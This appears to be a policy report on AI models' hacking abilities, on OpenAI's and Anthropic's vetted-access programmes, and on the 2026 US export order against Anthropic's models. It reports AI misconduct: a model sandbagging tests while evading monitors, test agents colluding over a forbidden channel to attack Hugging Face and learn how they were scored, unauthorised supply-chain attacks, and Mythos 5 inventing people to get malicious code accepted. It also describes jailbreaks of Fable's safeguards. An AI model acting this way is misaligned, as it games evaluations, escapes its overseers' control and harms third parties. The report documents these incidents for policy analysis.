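A failed capability test is weak evidence that a model is safe. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, and its successor solved every run it completed. A decision to leave a model unrestricted because it failed a test could be out of date within months, which matters most if the model is open-weight. A model may also fail because of a small budget or poor supporting software, and it can even fail deliberately. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected, though OpenAI's alignment tests otherwise found it less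 likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

### What have attackers done so far?

Reports of misuse in 2026 describe attacks much less sophisticated than those in the laboratory tests. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates by September, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that point, experts still had not seen attackers exploit flaws at a rate matching the number being found.

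Later that month the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software that lets an AI model run a hacking campaign. Most of this software was designed for security teams to test their own defences. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

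The NCSC said none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that good basic security would have prevented nearly all the incidents. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It also made them noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might change.

AI is already helping people carry out ordinary attacks, and there are more such attacks as a result. That is a narrower claim than the one about mass harm, and these reports describe nothing like Astra's attack on the browser. This may be because models with those skills are new and their safeguards are holding. It may also be that criminals don't need new flaws while so many organisations leave old ones unfixed. Or the most capable attackers may be evading detection, which would keep them out of the statistics.

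The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to hacking tools combined with cheap open-weight models or hosted access from illegal resellers. An identity check on Astra's customers would not stop attackers from using open-weight models. It might catch some resellers, if the company noticed that a verified customer was passing access on to others.

### Theft, and models that attack on their own

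Vetting customers is meant to prevent misuse by people who sign up for a model, so it does not stop a thief who copies the weights and can then run the model without safeguards. AISI ran its tests with the safeguards off, so they better indicate what a thief could do than what an ordinary customer could. The controls that matter against theft are computer security and checks on staff who can access the files. After the first warning about Astra, OpenAI strengthened its encryption of the weights and paused work on the model that did not meet its new security rules. An attacker could also take over the account of a vetted customer, a threat OpenAI plans for.

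A model can also cause harm when nobody is misusing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve turning known software flaws into working attacks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. The independent evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

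OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack. It also turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a trap to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But AISI reported in September that in its simulations, Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

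AISI had an incident of its own in the same month as the Hugging Face attack. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

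AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But other agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI cannot say how often this would happen outside a test, or to what extent the agents understood that their targets were real.

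OpenAI and AISI would both have passed any check on their identity, credentials or nationality. They could run these models with fewer safeguards because they were trusted. Tiered access would extend a similar privilege to more organisations, so it could reduce misuse while increasing the number of places where a model acting on its own could do serious damage.

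## How do AI companies vet users today?

OpenAI and Anthropic use tiered access to limit who can use their models' hacking skills. Security professionals can apply to have some safeguards lifted. The companies set nearly all the conditions and make nearly all the decisions themselves, although the US government helps Anthropic review applicants for its highest tier.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that many defenders should get advanced hacking skills, but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". By mid-April, participants included JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, the chipmaker NVIDIA and SpecterOps, the company that helped AISI build its Zero Energy range. OpenAI also gave AISI and its American counterpart a specialised security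 model, GPT-5.4 Cyber, to test.

In August OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work such as investigating a break-in, analysing malicious software or checking that a fix works. Red also covers authorised attacks, such as penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weak points.

The tiers relax different safeguards. At launch, Blue removed the separate filters that screen requests to the model, while Red gave access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse less often. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared how often each option completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

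| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference for requests like these, because the model still refused them with the filters removed. The test is OpenAI's own and covers only advanced requests, so it does not measure how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work.

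OpenAI has kept its newest models out of Blue. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI offered the following:

| Access | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Specialised security models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards, with one exception | None |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, plus GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

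A Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra only if they work in an organisation with Red approval. Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI has approved a few. An independent researcher can therefore pass every check and still get the same version of Astra as the general public. In August, OpenAI had described both tiers as available to approved individuals.

Some safeguards still apply to Red users. OpenAI may block a request that looks dangerous or send it to a different model, and the model itself may refuse. Users must agree to work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell their access.

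### How an individual applies to OpenAI

Suppose a freelance researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software wants Daybreak Blue. OpenAI takes her through six steps:

1. She signs in to a paid ChatGPT account and opens the application checklist. She must be at least 18.
2. She turns on Advanced Account Security, which replaces her password with two stronger ways of signing in. At least one must be a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it. A passkey saved on her phone does not count.
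3. She saves her recovery keys and signs back in, because the new setting logs her out everywhere.
4. She proves her identity.
5. She chooses which security key to use for Daybreak.
6. OpenAI reviews the application, and it can still turn her down.

OpenAI checks applicants' identities through Persona, an online identity verification company. The check includes a government ID, know-your-customer checks and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also considers how risky the application is, what the applicant plans to do, and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more broadly, so it may reject someone who has a valid ID and an honest purpose.

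If an applicant fails the identity check, the system may let them try again. If they remain ineligible, OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the decision or tell them what the checks found. Applicants in some regions cannot join.

The physical key is meant to stop someone from taking over a vetted account, for instance by tricking its owner into revealing a password. In August OpenAI announced that individuals would need one from 1 September, but its later help pages gave existing members until 1 October. Members who stop meeting the requirement lose their approval and have to verify their identity again. With the security setting on, a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

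OpenAI has already had to correct a fault in its verification process. It removed Blue access from the affected individuals and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

### How an organisation applies to OpenAI

A bank's security team goes through a different process. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask what the team can do, what defensive work it plans and which company account it will use. OpenAI may then verify the bank as an organisation instead of checking each employee's identity. Signing a large contract with OpenAI does not guarantee approval.

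After approval, OpenAI leaves the extra access switched off until the bank's administrators turn it on for particular employees, or for a particular project whose software sends requests directly to the models.

GPT-6 Cyber has the strictest conditions. The bank needs Red approval and then a separate approval for this model, and OpenAI verifies the bank's security setup. When the bank's software calls the model directly, the request must come from a network address on an approved list. Someone who steals the bank's credentials should therefore be unable to use them from a computer elsewhere.

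These approvals cover only internal work. A security firm that wants to use the models for its clients can apply to a separate partner programme, which lets approved firms build the models into products and services, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

### How Anthropic split one model into two

Anthropic began with a small group of organisations it chose itself. Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, which later became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations also had access. Anthropic chose organisations that build or maintain software that many others depend on, because fixing one flaw in an operating system can protect everyone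 who runs it. It covered much of the cost with up to $100 million in usage credits.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. They came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, telecommunications and healthcare organisations, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were also given access.

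Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, partly because it first needed better safeguards. On 9 June, it released a model of the same class to everyone as Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology. Glasswing partners and others who already had Mythos Preview got Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The US government's export restrictions soon interrupted access, but Anthropic has kept the two tiers of access.

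The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, "are the same underlying model", according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable, the public version, may therefore be just as capable as Mythos outside the restricted fields. On one test of scientific work, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that Fable's safeguards interrupted.

The split also means the vetting can be no stronger than Fable's safeguards. Someone who found a reliable jailbreak for Fable would get much of what Mythos offers without being vetted.

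In August Anthropic added a way for people to benefit from Mythos without being able to instruct it. Its Claude Security service uses the model to scan a customer's code, then returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, because a malicious user cannot steer the model towards an attack.

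### How to get fewer safeguards from Anthropic

Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program that lifted some safeguards on its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. In October it merged this programme and Glasswing into one scheme with three tiers (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). All three tiers now include Mythos 5.2 but permit different work. The table shows each tier's terms in early December (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

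| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

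A freelance researcher would probably find Anthropic's lowest tier more useful than Daybreak Blue, because the Anthropic tier includes the company's strongest model with fewer safeguards. She needs a paid account and a physical government ID, and Anthropic may ask her for a live selfie. She must also describe her security work and accept the terms, but the listed requirements don't include a professional certificate or reference. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that it has certain security controls.

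Anthropic asks for much more evidence at the Red Team tier. An established testing firm must show one recognised sign of its standing, such as a testing accreditation, full membership of an international association of security response teams, or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
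- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a work contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed

Anthropic requires a company that tests its own systems to name its team's leader, give evidence of its security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The company must also show what the team can do, using certificates, published work or a past report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

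For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant in depth with the US government. The applicant must show that it has permission to test critical systems and explain what work it cannot do with Red Team tier access. Running a power station is not enough to qualify, because most operators need only defensive help. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without needing new approval for the models available at the time.

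Anthropic has also listed reasons why it might refuse an organisation. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said that it considers:

- whether the organisation's main business is defensive
- whether Anthropic can confirm who the organisation is and what it does
- the laws where it operates, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access
- the risk that the model's abilities could end up with someone else
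- whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, for whom Anthropic is more cautious

A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. An applicant that qualifies for a lower tier can use that tier while Anthropic considers the rest of the application.

Customers remain subject to controls after approval. At the two upper tiers, a customer may add only members of the team named in its application. If it exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces there lose the extra access until it removes the surplus users. Anthropic normally keeps members' data to look for misuse, by default for 30 days for Mythos models. It prohibits some activities at every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage.

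Price does little to keep people out. Beyond the free credits, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it generated. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, about two-thirds less.

### Identity checks on other Anthropic users

Anthropic also asks some people who have not applied to any special programme to prove their identity. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, a user might see a request when trying to use "certain capabilities", during routine platform checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. These descriptions give an ordinary user little idea of what would trigger a request.

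Anthropic, like OpenAI, uses Persona to check users' identities. The user photographs an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says this usually takes less than five minutes. Photocopies, digital IDs, student cards and employee badges are not accepted. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for instance to consider an appeal. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is. A user who runs out of attempts can contact Anthropic through a form.

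### Access for biologists

Approval for security work does not lift Anthropic's safeguards on biology. In late August, Fable was still blocking professional questions about biology and drug development because the answers could be dual-use. Researchers in those fields had to use the less powerful Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. Anthropic was setting up a separate programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos, and had enrolled the first participants.

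Biologists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's announcements do not specify what evidence biologists must provide, although penetration testers can read a detailed list of what they need before applying. This omission matters if Wybitul is right that the riskiest biology should require an existing qualification.

Anthropic does publish a credential requirement for a separate offer of 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions for scientists. The applicant must lead research, or hold an equivalent position, at a university or non-profit institution. They can then add other members of their laboratory. The offer does not lift Claude's restrictions on biology.

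### Which controls do these programmes contain?

All the application routes include some form of identity verification, although an organisation's employees may not each have to verify their identity. Credential checks are clearest at Anthropic's Red Team tier, where applicants need evidence from outside bodies or samples of past work. Individuals face weaker checks. A stricter rule could exclude self-taught researchers who find serious flaws but may have no formal qualifications, and these programmes are supposed to help such people.

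Neither company says that it investigates an applicant's criminal record, contacts or finances. Anthropic comes closest, requiring organisations that apply for its two upper tiers to attest that they have "background checks" in place, but it does not specify what these should cover or how recent they should be. Customers are attesting to checks on their own staff, and a firm that only telephones former employers might feel able to do so. OpenAI's know-your-customer checks and "trust signals" could go beyond confirming identity, but OpenAI does not disclose the basis for its decisions. The government, which takes part in reviewing Specialized Access, might also inquire more deeply, though Anthropic's terms describe a review of organisations and not of each user.

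These programmes also include something like an export control. OpenAI excludes some regions, and Anthropic considers whether a foreign legal system could force a customer to share its access. Both companies can therefore turn away an applicant because of where it operates, even if its staff are honest and well qualified. Neither lists an individual's nationality as a reason for refusal.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how well the checks work, because neither company says on its programme pages how many people have applied or been refused. For Glasswing, only the number Anthropic admitted is known, about 200 organisations by June. Anthropic has acknowledged that Red Team reviews are running late, which suggests strong demand, but outsiders can't tell from this how many legitimate testers it rejects or how many dangerous applicants it stops.

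## What happened when the US put export controls on a model?

In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. The licence requirement lasted 18 days. This was the first known time the US had used export controls to restrict a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

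| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with other partners to follow |

### Before the order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public and restricted versions of the same model, on 9 June. Mythos 5's predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, came out in April, which some accounts mistakenly give as the release date of Mythos 5.

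When Fable's filters detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, they passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. At the launch, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks, without finding any. However, AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic warned that ruling out such jailbreaks was probably impossible.

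Anthropic had told government officials about the release several times and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

Many officials already distrusted Anthropic. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. A dispute about Mythos followed. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get access, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source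 close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Even before Fable came out, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its researchers were testing Fable that week. They found a way past the safeguards that gave them information an attacker could use, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking skills of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. It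 is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m. Eastern time they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified "national security threat", according to an Anthropic source. Anthropic left the models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

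The letter required a licence for any export, reexport or transfer of the models to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches. Harvard Law Review notes that the public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it four days later. Lawyers questioned whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, and a customer with employees in Canada sued.

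### Why Americans lost access too

The order would have let American citizens keep using both models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company already kept its models from foreign adversaries, but blocking a country is much easier than identifying every foreign person. A French engineer working in Chicago, for example, connects from an American IP address and may pay with an American bank card.

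Anthropic could not have identified foreign persons from their passports alone, because permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. It would also have needed to know the immigration status of anyone with a foreign passport.

Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software. Suppose a retailer has built Fable into a tool that its staff use to answer customers. Anthropic sees requests from the retailer's account but may not know which employee sent them. Greenberg Traurig warned that customers might therefore need controls on their own internal tools, automated agents, and any other system that forwards requests to a restricted model. For a nationality rule to work, Anthropic would have had to rely on thousands of customers to check their own staff and contractors.

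During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. The law firm HSF Kramer presumes this was an attempt to comply with the order. Anthropic did not mention a nationality check when it announced Fable's return.

The episode is good evidence that a government cannot impose a nationality rule overnight on a product with hundreds of millions of users. It is much weaker evidence about a rule that companies have had a year to prepare for. With accurate records of users' nationalities, Anthropic might have kept serving its many American customers and shut out only foreign users, such as the French engineer.

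### Was the bypass dangerous?

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. In talks, officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking skills.

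Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government and with Amazon. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model than Fable.

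If that is right, nearly all the harm that the results in the Amazon report could enable was possible without Fable. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its models back. The tests also cover only what the Amazon researchers obtained, and someone else might have got more from the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the hacking skills that set Mythos apart.

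Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

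The officials' worry does not depend on the particular flaws in the report, though, because Fable's safeguards restricted a model that Anthropic itself described as better at hacking than any other. Even a small gap in those safeguards was a reason to look for larger ones. AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak made that worry more reasonable. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This would explain why the government acted against Fable and left GPT-5.5 alone, even though both could find the same flaws.

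A nationality rule was still a strange response to a jailbreak. An American criminal could use the technique as easily as a foreign spy, and the order did not require Anthropic to stop him. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need a jailbreak because Anthropic had already lifted the hacking safeguards for them. The order makes more sense as a response to the fear of foreign intelligence services, and perhaps to the earlier dispute over who had Mythos.

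The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly". Anthropic's side says it had no warning that officials saw a national security threat. Both accounts could be largely true, since Anthropic had heard about the jailbreak from Amazon but considered it minor. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, while others thought the company had provoked it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

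In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, did not need to sign off on this kind of letter.

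There is no public evidence that the shutdown prevented an attack. A report that a group linked to China might gain access to Mythos rests on anonymous sources, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* points out. On the night of the order, Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable that had led to harm (its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives its full objections). Anyone planning to misuse Fable lost access to it for more than two weeks. But defenders also lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and the weaker models that could find the same flaws stayed online.

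### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, a standard that many security experts think no current model can meet.

Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

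On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on it. Lutnick could change the list at any time.

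Access to Mythos 5 now depended on a person's employer instead of their nationality, so an Indian engineer at an approved power company could use the model while an American at a company that was not on the list had to wait. This control was also much easier to apply, because Anthropic already knew its Glasswing partners and could switch on access for each approved organisation. That is probably why Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable, which was meant for the public and stayed offline.

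Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. His letter listed three things that Anthropic had agreed to do, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

- look for security risks proactively and address them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

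Anthropic's own announcement went into more detail. The company said it would:

- give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
- quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share its new safeguards for testing
- provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security
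- work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard

The government imposed the controls because foreign intelligence services might get the models, and it lifted them in return for better filters, testing and reporting. Some of this was not new, because Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. None of the published terms requires Anthropic to check anyone's nationality.

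The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Foreign organisations in Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 than the approved American ones. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when to restore their access.

### The effect on other companies

The order applied only to Anthropic, but the government also asked OpenAI to release its next models, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners first. OpenAI did so on 26 June and told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

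Ten days before the order against Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme that lets developers show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that BIS could restrict models from companies that stay out of the scheme, and that developers now understand this. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would be afraid to defy the White House.

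Anthropic's customers could still use Opus 4.8 during the shutdown, but they had learned that they could lose access to a model within hours. The company later warned investors in the prospectus for its planned share sale that the government could take similar action again and that this could seriously damage its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

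## What can export law control, and what can it not?

The June order treated a foreign person's use of Fable as an export of Fable. The Commerce Department had never read the law that way, and no court has ruled on whether that reading is correct. Export law mainly deals with things one party hands to another, such as a machine part or a technical drawing. An AI company can provide a model's weights, access to a model hosted on its own computers, or the model's answers. US export law fits weights fairly well, but it is doubtful whether it covers hosted access. It probably covers some answers, but nobody has worked out how a company could comply.

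### Lists, licences and private letters

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, cover dual-use goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Some exports need a licence because the item is on BIS's control list, which gives each type of item a code and sets out where it may go without a licence. An item not on the list can still need a licence because of who will receive it or how they will use it.

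BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, with no published rule or public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and that a public rule often follows. NVIDIA received letters about its sales to China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer.

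The letter to Anthropic used the same tool much more broadly, covering every foreign person instead of a few suspect buyers. It relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers the risk Lutnick cited, that items could reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials a factual basis for worrying about those services, but it knows of no precedent for using that worry to restrict everyone else, such as a hospital in Canada.

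### Weights, and the rule that nobody had to follow

Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. Even so, the legal category is slightly awkward, because "technology" has to be information needed for some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the June letter never identified that item.

The United States once wrote a rule specifically for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the rule covered closed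 models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and BIS would refuse applications by default.

The rule also controlled advanced chips, and it sorted the world into three groups:

- **Eighteen allies and partners**, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based there could use an exception to the licence requirements if they met certain conditions.
- **Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, plus Macau.** The existing strict rules on chips stayed in place.
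- **Everywhere else.** Each country had a limit on the number of advanced chips it could import, and companies could exceed it by agreeing to security measures.

BIS treated weights even more cautiously than chips because a smuggler has to move chips physically, while stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". The rule did not restrict hosted access, because BIS wanted people abroad to be able to use even the strongest models while the weights stayed in secure places.

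Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule "stifled American innovation". The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. BIS removed most of it, including the list entry for weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

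The control list therefore no longer has an entry written for model weights. BIS could still block a particular transfer because of the recipient, or send another letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could make a public rule by using the list's temporary category for newly controlled items and specifying which technical features of a model cause concern. That would improve on the Diffusion Rule's threshold, which measured the computing used to train a model rather than what the model could do. A small model trained on viral genomes could fall far below the threshold of 10^26 operations and still be more dangerous than a large model used mostly to write emails.

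A control on model weights would hardly affect ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. It would affect foreign employees of AI companies, because giving them access to the weights would be a deemed export. Rozenshtein points out that this could shut out some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problem the government is worried about.

### Why publishing a model takes it out of export law

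The regulations don't apply to "published" information or software, which broadly means that the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Licensing the export of something anyone can download would achieve little and would hinder research and public debate.

Open-weight models benefit from this exclusion. The Diffusion Rule exempted them explicitly, and BIS described this as its general practice. Under that rule, an American company would have needed a licence to send its best model to one laboratory in Brazil, but not to post the same file online, where anyone, including the Russian military, could download it.

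The exclusion makes less sense when a company is still deciding whether to publish, which is the last point at which a control could do any good. Export law currently leaves that decision to the company. BIS could narrow the exclusion by changing its own regulations. In the 1990s, the government kept encryption software out of the exclusion, which led to a fight over free speech.

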